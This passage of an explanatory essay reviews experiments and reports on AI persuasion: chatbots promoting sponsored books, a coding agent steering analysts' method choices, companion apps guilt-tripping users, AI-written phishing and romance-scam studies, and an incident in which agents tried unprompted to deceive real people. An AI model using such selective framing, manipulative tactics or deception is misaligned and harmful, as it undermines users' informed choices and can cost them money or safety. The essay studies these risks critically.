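The promoting chatbot persuaded about 47% of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book with the neutral chatbot (34.4 / 73.2). This is nearly twice the rate for petition signatures, but choosing a sponsored book was also easier than signing a petition, since participants were going to choose a book anyway and the sponsored one required no extra money or effort.

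The models rarely made things up. They wrote at length about the sponsored books, but described the other books briefly and with added warnings. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models disparaged the alternatives more. The simulated chatbot that misled users by choosing which true facts to mention worked in a similar way.

It is harder to say whether these readers lost anything. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the books were no worse than the others on average. In the chats, each sponsored book was among the five closest matches to a search the AI ran for the reader. Participants could have read reviews elsewhere, but the researchers had asked them not to.

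Salvi and colleagues did test whether people valued their choice. Each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between groups, so promotion changed which book people chose but didn't clearly change their willingness to give up a dollar for it. The researchers then revealed the experiment's purpose, named the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the three groups with a promoting chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time.

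Most of those who had kept their book therefore still chose to keep it when they knew about the promotion. But both offers gave people a choice between the book and a dollar, not between the book and the one they would have picked without the chatbot. Offering to swap the book for another one after the debriefing would have better tested whether the AI had led people away from what they really wanted.

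In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 participants plan a trip to Paris with an AI that described one real hotel as "a boutique gem" and gave a nearby rival a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings, and participants could follow a link to check both. Most travellers would therefore consider it the worse choice, though some might prefer it for other reasons.

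This was one of ten attempts at steering, spread over the trip and a work task. When given no warnings, participants went along with 71.7% of them. Nobody booked a room. The study also had no group with an unbiased AI, so we don't know how many of these suggestions people would have accepted anyway.

### Labels and warnings

In the bookshop experiment, an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the label but did not connect it with what the chatbot was saying. A label shows which product someone has paid to promote, but not that the chatbot's criticism of the other books is part of the promotion.

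Warnings during the conversation may work better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues added a cartoon dog that barked and showed a short message, which users could dismiss, when a separate AI detected one of five manipulative patterns. People went along with 53.7% of the steering attempts with these warnings, compared with 71.7% without them. When people had to reply to each warning in writing, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure. Teaching people about the patterns beforehand had no significant effect.

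Participants could mark any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never marked one that was, and the warnings did not significantly raise the number they marked. People may have become more careful in general without working out what was wrong. The warnings also had an advantage they would lack in ordinary use, because the detector was checking for exactly the patterns the researchers had scripted.

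*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings on 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective. The interface highlighted manipulative wording, explained the tactic and identified the aim it might serve. Among people who saw the warnings, the AI shifted beliefs towards its objective 78% less than among people who saw none. The study did not measure what people did afterwards. The hotel study found a difference between recognising manipulation and resisting it, which is a reason to test behaviour separately.

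### Why the losses are so small

No ethics board should approve an experiment in which an AI talks people out of their savings, even though researchers could learn a great deal from it. For this reason, Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases, and they told every participant at the end which options had been best. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance study, a market simulation was supposed to decide what happened to the bonuses participants staked, but it never ran.

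We therefore don't know how quickly AI's influence falls as people stand to lose more and have more reason to check. Participants also have good reason to believe that a university or a well-known company won't let them come to harm, so they may trust an AI more in a study than they would outside it. Both points suggest that experiments overstate the danger.

Other safeguards could make these experiments understate how easily AI can steer people towards worse choices. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate. Among participants, those with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase. Debriefing also ends the deception within the hour, so researchers can't see whether someone would have kept following bad advice for months.

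Ethics also limits how aggressively researchers can instruct an AI to manipulate real people. Akbulut and colleagues were able to give the model more aggressive instructions when they replaced the human participants with simulated ones. When told to manipulate these simulated participants, the model used a manipulative technique in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real people. The simulated participants may have provoked different behaviour from the model, and their responses don't show whether a real person would have given in.

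Researchers could avoid part of this problem by offering large prizes, like the one worth more than a month's income in the Nairobi study. They could let an AI steer people away from the prize, then pay everyone in full afterwards. Until then, participants would need to believe that a mistake would lose them the money, so an ethics board would still have to weigh the distress and the deception. The experiment would show how people behave when they might miss out on a large gain, but they might be more careful with money they already have.

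### Company thresholds and European law

Google DeepMind uses experiments like these to help decide whether a model is safe to release. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. Two months later, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level, a conclusion based partly on earlier results from Akbulut and colleagues' studies.

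We can't tell how close a model is to that level from an odds ratio of 1.5 for staking £1. The company has to judge how the effect would change with larger sums, more vulnerable people and months of conversation, none of which the experiments measure. The experiments are more useful for comparing models, since it would be a reason for concern if a new model moved people much further than its predecessor in the same test.

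OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its Preparedness Framework, which serves a similar purpose, originally tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks, but the company removed persuasion in April 2025. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can catch some harmful uses, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability that would prevent a model's release.

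Article 5 of the EU's AI Act regulates what an AI system does to people, regardless of how capable the system is. Its main rule on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. An AI system breaks the rule if such a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The rule covers techniques that have this effect as well as those meant to have it, so the provider need not have intended it. A separate rule covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

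Randomised experiments are good at showing that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the bookshop experiment shows this clearly. But buying a sponsored novel is not significant harm, so a shop that steered its customers this way would probably not break Article 5, though it might break consumer law on hidden advertising. An assistant that used the same methods to get our saver to put her pension into an unsuitable fund could well break Article 5.

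Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, because they can observe this before release, whereas significant harm may appear only afterwards. Their own results show why that measure isn't enough by itself, since the model that used manipulative techniques less than a third as often changed about as many minds about policy.

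## Following an AI's advice without being argued into it

Someone who asks an assistant for help has already given it her attention. She usually asks when she is about to decide, so she has little time to forget the answer or hear the other side. She may also have no firm view yet, so the assistant doesn't have to change her mind.

She can still check the answer, but that takes effort. Suppose our saver would lose £9,000 by following bad advice about her pension, and an evening's research would catch half of the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the research is worth £225 to her on average (0.05 × 0.5 × £9,000). If she thinks it is wrong only once in 1,000, the research seems worth £4.50, and she will sensibly skip it. But she may have formed that impression by asking about recipes and train times, where she would soon notice a mistake, and the assistant may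 be wrong far more often about pensions.

Finding time to check is even harder when the AI also does the work. Anthropic found that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, generally decide what to build and leave the agent to decide how. According to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person to respond, so anyone who stops to examine each choice slows the work down.

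### A coding agent with a randomly chosen preference

Experts who use an agent are supposed to make the important decisions themselves, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether they do. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who report the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 analysts trained in causal inference (working out what causes what from data) to evaluate an advice service run by a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour, then advised the cooperative's board whether to extend the service to all its farms or close it.

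The analysts had to make four choices of method before they could make a recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much each group of farms changed over time | Compare the groups directly and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined the service | All the cooperative's members |
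| How to weight the farms | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Unlike the assistants with hidden goals in earlier experiments, the agent was told to make an honest case, leave the data alone and change its recommendation if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

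Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four choices of method, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

The German technology site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position on 77% of the decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

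Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The agent gave reasons, and some analysts may have weighed them and found them convincing, which would be rational persuasion. Others probably deferred, especially on decisions where they asked nothing and offered no view, although someone can weigh an argument silently. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far analysts followed the agent.

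### How small choices settled the large one

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, but chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). They also seemed 23 points more likely to contradict their own estimate when the agent favoured doing so, but that result is even less certain.

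By then, however, the analysts' earlier choices had limited what they could sensibly recommend. The board wanted to extend the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that each choice of method could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. An analyst who had followed the agent's advice and reached an estimate well above 4% would find it hard to recommend closing the service, whatever the agent favoured at that stage.

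A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the estimate starts at 3.5%, and each of the four choices raises or lowers it by one point. If at least three of them raise it, the result is 5.5% or 7.5%, comfortably above what the board wants. An analyst who picked every option at random would get such a result 31% of the time. If the agent always favoured the option that raised the estimate, and the analyst independently followed it on each choice with a probability of 86%, the chance would be

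$$0.86^4 + 4 \times 0.86^3 \times 0.14 \approx 90\%$$

The agent could therefore largely determine the recommendation without mentioning it.

Something similar seems to have happened in the trial. Among analysts who recommended either extending or closing the service, the four coin flips about method correctly predicted the recommendation 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of fewer than 51 recommendations, so the exact figure is uncertain. The researchers registered their main analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though the 72-point effect is too large for that to matter much.

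Agents favour some options even when nobody tells them to. When the researchers left the agent free to choose, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams each hired an analyst who used this agent, their reports might agree mainly because the analysts had all used the same agent. The board could reasonably, but wrongly, treat the ten matching reports as strong evidence. This could happen without anyone planning it, which is the kind of accidental influence that Altman said worried him.

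### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These figures don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. If someone asks a statistician why she weighted all farms equally, a statistical reason is a better answer than "the software suggested it". But other evidence suggests that experts often miss such influences. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which altered asking prices on property listings swayed estate agents and students about equally. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while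 most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

It makes little difference to the report's readers whether the analyst forgot the agent's role or left it out. In the blog post *AI advice and expert judgment*, the data scientist Turner (2026) points out that an analysis can look sound and contain no errors while depending on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer looking for mistakes would find none. Asking people how much they relied on AI may not help either, since half of these analysts would have claimed most of the credit.

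The trial shows that experts readily adopt an agent's preferences, but nobody lost anything by deferring, since both options were reasonable and the agent was honest. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and all worked on the same invented data. They may have had little reason to prefer either option, so 86% may overstate how often experts would defer on a subject they know well.

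Deferring may even have come with better work. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Six of them (55%) made serious errors of method or coding, compared with 6% of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. But 11 is a small group, and because they chose not to use AI, they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or care. The researchers could have settled this by randomly assigning some analysts to work alone.

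### Do people act on a chatbot's personal advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), an AISI study, tested whether people act on AI advice about their own lives. The researchers recruited 2,302 British adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice.

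| | Discussed a personal issue | Discussed hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being just after the conversation | Slightly lower than the hobbies group's | |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No clear difference | |

People reported following advice almost as often when it was hard to reverse or would have serious consequences. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested. Giving the model personal information about the user had a small effect, raising the share of people who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

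These rates are high, given that at least a quarter of people usually fail to act even on their own intentions. But they are self-reported, and participants who wanted to seem cooperative may have exaggerated. They also include people who would have acted anyway. For example, a woman who was already thinking of asking for a raise may have asked for one without the chatbot's advice. The hobbies group can't be used to estimate how many people would have acted anyway, because its members received advice on other topics. To find out, researchers could record what each person was considering beforehand, then randomly decide whether the chatbot recommends it.

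Following the advice did not clearly improve people's lives. Those who followed it reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to take the advice and to feel better.

The advice was rarely dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues used a second AI to block harmful messages, and it would have protected 22 of the 2,302 participants from at least one. This made the study ethical, but it also means we can't use it to learn how often people follow harmful advice. The conversations were also short and mostly about everyday problems, unlike the chatbot conversations in the lawsuits.

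### Handing over decisions in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful reliance in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns. They asked whether a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The last is close to acting against one's considered preferences.

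Some users in the study asked for every line of a romantic exchange, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending it. Many appeared to send each message unchanged and then come back for the next. Others asked whether a partner was abusive or whether to leave a job, and accepted the answer without question. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

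Evidence that someone had actually acted against their values was much rarer, appearing in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In typical cases, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, writing things such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 such cases daily.

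The true rate could be higher, because few people who regret taking a chatbot's advice go back and tell it. But some of the 270 may not belong in the count, because people also regret reasonable decisions that turn out badly. A message to an ex-partner, for example, can fail even when it says what the sender meant.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk. A company that trains its model on users' immediate approval could therefore unintentionally encourage this kind of reliance. Sharma and colleagues also suggest a more innocent explanation, that people may simply like to defer.

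### Attachment and obedience

Someone can be attached to a chatbot and want to keep talking to it without doing what it says, just as many people love a parent whose advice they ignore. The analysts, by contrast, followed an agent they had known for an hour and had no reason to care about. Experiments have found more evidence that AI can make people attached to it than that attachment makes them do what it says.

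In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AISI researchers gave about 2,000 adults access to an AI for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it behave more like a companion or more like a tool. Immediately after a conversation, mood scores were 2.5 percentage points higher with the companion-like version. This advantage shrank over time. Neither version improved people's emotional or social health, but the companion-like version increased some measures of attachment.

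People may come to feel close to an AI even if it wasn't specially designed as a companion. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered them. In another trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The conversations changed whom they wanted to talk to about personal issues, even among people who had not chosen AI for support. This could affect later decisions, because people who stop asking friends for advice lose an easy way to check what the chatbot tells them.

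*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. Participants also chose to use the service themselves, so people whose social lives were already deteriorating may have turned to chatbots for that reason.

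Some companion apps use the relationship to get something from the user, usually more of her time. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had an AI pose as a user on six apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. They collected 1,200 replies and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if she had not said goodbye. The researchers also tested such appeals on people and found that the appeals can delay a goodbye.

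Staying in a chat for a few extra minutes takes little effort, and people may do it out of politeness, so it is weak evidence of whether they would lend money to a companion or leave a partner on its advice. The best evidence connecting attachment to more serious actions comes from Sharma and colleagues. Among conversations that already carried some risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is only a correlation, and users in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached and to act rashly. A better test would randomly assign people a companion or a tool for a month, then have each recommend the same mildly unwise purchase.

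### When it makes sense to defer

Deferring to a competent AI can be as reasonable as following a doctor's advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated AI models' answers to people's personal problems as more effective and warmer than the most popular human answers on Reddit. Someone who insisted on deciding everything for herself would often choose worse, and more slowly, than someone who asked GPT-4o.

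A small difference in an adviser's accuracy can determine whether following its financial advice makes or loses money. In the earlier example, the saver stood to gain £1,000 or lose £9,000 by switching funds, so she needed to be at least 90% sure before switching. If an assistant that recommends switching is right 95% of the time, following it gains her £500 on average. If it is right only 85% of the time, following it loses her £500 on average. With the less accurate assistant, a check that caught half the bad recommendations and never rejected a good one would turn that loss into an average gain of £175, before counting the effort of checking. A researcher who measures only how often people defer can't distinguish someone who follows the better assistant unchecked, which is worthwhile, from someone who follows the worse one just as often.

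A more useful measure is how much less often people follow advice when it is bad. In the quiz with a deceptive adviser, people gave the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but far from perfectly. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. But rejecting poorly reasoned advice won't protect people from bad advice that comes with good reasons.

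Neither the analyst trial nor the study of personal advice shows how well people reject bad advice, because the researchers made sure participants received almost none. A follow-up to the analyst trial could have the agent occasionally recommend a method that a competent analyst should recognise as wrong, and pay participants for avoiding it. If participants followed the wrong recommendations nearly as often as the reasonable ones, their deference would be dangerous even if the agent was usually right.

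Accuracy is also not enough when a decision depends on what someone values. Whether to count every farm equally or give large ones more weight depends partly on whose gains matter, and the cooperative's members might want to decide that themselves. Similarly, an assistant may know far more than the saver about funds but not how much she would mind losing £9,000. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat deference as harmful only when it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to act against their own values.

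Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could point out when there is a choice to make, give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering one. Asking for the user's view first might help less than expected, since analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. It would at least record what users thought before they heard the agent's view, so a reviewer could compare that with what they finally did.

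## Fraud and other cases of serious harm

Fraud is the clearest evidence that communication alone can get people to act against their material interests. Researchers cannot ethically run experiments that take people's savings, but fraudsters take them every day, usually just by talking or writing to their victims. Until recently, humans did almost all of this talking and writing, so we also need to work out what AI adds.

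### Reported losses and AI's share of them

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Some of those crimes, such as data breaches, involve little persuasion. But $15.6 billion of the losses came from the five costliest kinds of fraud, which usually depend on someone believing a lie.

| Fraud | What the victim wrongly believes | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
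|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fake investment is real and profitable | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | A payment request comes from a colleague or supplier | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech support | The caller will fix a problem with a device or account | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance | An online partner is sincere | $0.9 billion | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | A real official is demanding money | $0.8 billion | $24,600 |

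The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. This total overlaps with the FBI's, so the two can't be added together. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official attributes the rise partly to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. She says reported losses are a fraction of actual losses because many victims never report them.

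British figures separate persuasion from theft more clearly because banks distinguish unauthorised fraud, such as the use of a stolen card, from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals persuade victims to send the money themselves. In 2025, unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703.4 million while authorised losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), says criminals are using AI to "industrialise operations".

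In its 2025 figures, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, twice the overall average, but this doesn't show that AI makes people lose more. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, where losses are large anyway.

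The FBI acknowledges that its figure may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and they have no way of knowing, for example, that a scammer used a chatbot to translate his messages. The figure also includes losses that AI did not cause, because some of these victims would have lost the same money to a scammer working without it.

### Why fraud works

The largest losses in 2025, a reported $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency investment scams. In a typical case, as the FBI describes it, a stranger contacts the victim online and offers investment advice. The victim puts money into a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and puts in more. When she tries to withdraw the money, the scammers charge her taxes and fees, then disappear.

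At each stage, the victim does what would make sense if the story were true. Suppose our saver believes that her account on such a platform holds £50,000, and the platform asks for £5,000 in tax before releasing it. Paying looks like an excellent deal, but the account is empty, so she loses another £5,000. Financial incentives usually make people careful. Here they help the fraudster, because the more she thinks she has in the account, the more she will pay to get it out.

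The saver might sensibly test the platform by withdrawing a small sum first. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors forced to take part. They found that fake platforms often allow real withdrawals early on. If the saver initially thinks the platform is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and assumes that only one fake platform in ten would ever pay out, a successful withdrawal makes her 91% sure that this one is genuine. But scammers expect this test, and if 95% of fake platforms pay out small sums, she should be only 51% sure.

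By then she has also taken several small steps, from answering a message to making a first deposit. Freedman and Fraser's experiment with Californian housewives suggests that each step could make the next easier. Most of the conditions for loss described earlier also apply, since the speaker hides his aim and she can't easily check his claims.

Scam workers look for people who have money and seem lonely or trusting, and drop those who reply rarely or keep raising doubts, so fraud victims are not a random sample of the public. In one Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87% of the roughly 300 staff made first contact or built trust, and senior staff took over only to ask for large sums. Even if most people who reached that stage paid, we would learn little about how most people would respond to a stranger's message.

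### AI-written phishing emails

Phishing messages pretend to come from a trustworthy source to get people to click a link or reveal information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent one of four kinds of email to each of 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. An AI that researched its targets online and wrote to them individually got 54% of them to click. Human experts also got 54%, AI with human help got 56%, and an ordinary spam email got 12%.

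Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 73%. The participants had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. Many may have clicked because they expected a relevant message from the study.

Reuters (2025) worked with Heiding to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Reuters compares this with simulations run by clients of the security company Proofpoint, in which 5.8% of emails fooled employees. But each volunteer received several emails, so the share of emails that worked was probably lower than 11%. The test also had no human-written emails for comparison.

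*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, covered 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
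| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising emails with AI almost triples the click rate. However, the groups they compared were different, because an AI can personalise an email only for someone with information online, and most people who got generic emails had none. They also sent generic emails to about 600 randomly chosen people with information online, and about 6% clicked. Personalisation therefore seems to have raised the click rate by a little over 4 percentage points, less than doubling it.

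More information about a target did not help the AI. Among the third of targets with the most information online, only 6.3% clicked on its personalised emails, compared with over 12% of the others. When it had more material, the AI paraphrased more and used fewer specific details. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 American workers, showing them AI-written phishing emails with increasing amounts of information about their jobs and colleagues. With each extra level of detail, the odds that they said they would click rose by 28%, but details that were wrong or out of place made them suspicious. The workers knew the emails were simulated, so the survey measured only stated intentions.

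The German results probably understate what AI could do, because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing and the researchers used fairly small AI models that could run on their own computers. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through.

None of these experiments measured a loss. In the three that recorded clicks, the links led only to a survey or an explanation, so clicking was a small step, well short of handing over a password or money. An 85-year-old volunteer in the Reuters test clicked on an offer of discounts he said he didn't need, and couldn't explain why. He had come much closer to harm the previous Christmas, when he gave his card details to a real scammer and his bank blocked the $200 charge.

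### An AI and a person compete for trust

Romance scams depend on weeks of conversation, so a single email can't test them. Gressel and colleagues therefore had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI told to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' methods, and the researchers kept the conversations platonic. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished.

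On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% (ten people) agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% (four people) when the person did. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener.

The gap in compliance amounts to only six people. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four volunteers who complied with the person also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The person recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, not experienced scammers.

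Installing a free app takes a minute and is easy to undo, so the experiment is better evidence that an AI can win people's trust while posing as a person than that those people would send it money.

### More attempts, better attempts or both

The total amount fraudsters take is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss. Of these three, AI's effect on the number of attempts is the clearest. In an experiment by Czybik and colleagues, an expert took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 personalised emails. The AI took about 45 seconds per email, so it could write roughly 930 in that time on a single graphics processor. At the experiment's click rates, the expert's emails would get 24 clicks and the AI's about 97.

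The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. The expert's emails cost about $15 per click if we value his time at $30 an hour. An attacker could therefore prefer AI even though each of its emails is less than half as likely to succeed. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

The evidence on success rates is mixed. AI-written emails did better than generic ones in both experiments that compared them. They did as well as human experts' emails in the smaller experiment, but much worse than a human expert's in the larger one. In the WhatsApp study, AI was better than people at building trust, but those people were not professionals.

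Fraud can cause large losses even when it rarely succeeds. Suppose one in 10,000 people contacted falls for a fake investment. At three cents per message, the scammers spend $300 on first messages for each victim, while the average reported loss to investment fraud is $118,500. The difference would easily cover weeks of conversation with the people who reply.

Scam workers now drop doubtful targets because their time is limited. If an AI can keep talking to those people at almost no cost, the share of conversations that end in a payment will fall, but more people may lose money overall.

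Fraudsters have already adopted AI for part of this work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. They typically used it to translate and polish messages and to draft replies, which let workers approach people whose language they don't speak. But none described an AI running a whole scam. Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than automation, and that their most skilled people handled the final requests for money. We therefore have good evidence that AI helps people commit fraud, but little evidence of how well it would do alone at the stage where victims lose the most.

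AI can also help potential victims. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would raise false alarms. Such a check would work less well for romance scams, because most of the messages are friendly and harmless when read one at a time. Three commercial content filters detected none of 250 simulated romance-scam conversations.

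An AI may try to deceive people even when nobody has told it to, as in the AISI cybersecurity test mentioned earlier. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents' attempts to deceive real people in July 2026 all failed, and the one member of the public who opened the malicious code was suspicious of it and used an isolated environment.

### Self-harm and violence after chatbot conversations

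Several court cases concern people who harmed themselves or others after long conversations with a chatbot. These cases differ from fraud because the companies had nothing to gain from the harm, and nobody claims they instructed the chatbots to cause it.

In 2023 an English court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for offences that included a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a weapon on Christmas Day 2021. He had earlier exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which encouraged him when he told it his plan. But Chail was psychotic at the time, and he said he wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919. The chatbot did not give him that motive, though it may have made him more determined.

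The best-known American cases are civil lawsuits, and their claims are allegations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an emotional dependence that led to his suicide. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not rule on what caused his death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility and says in a court filing that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had considered suicide before he began using it. Another lawsuit from 2025 alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a Connecticut man's delusions about his mother before he killed her and himself.

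A transcript of what a chatbot said to someone in danger may be enough to show that the product is badly designed, but it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already thinking about suicide. A chatbot that reinforces one person's despair may also persuade another to call a friend. Conversations that help are unlikely to reach a court or a newspaper, so we can't infer the balance of harm and benefit from the cases we hear about.

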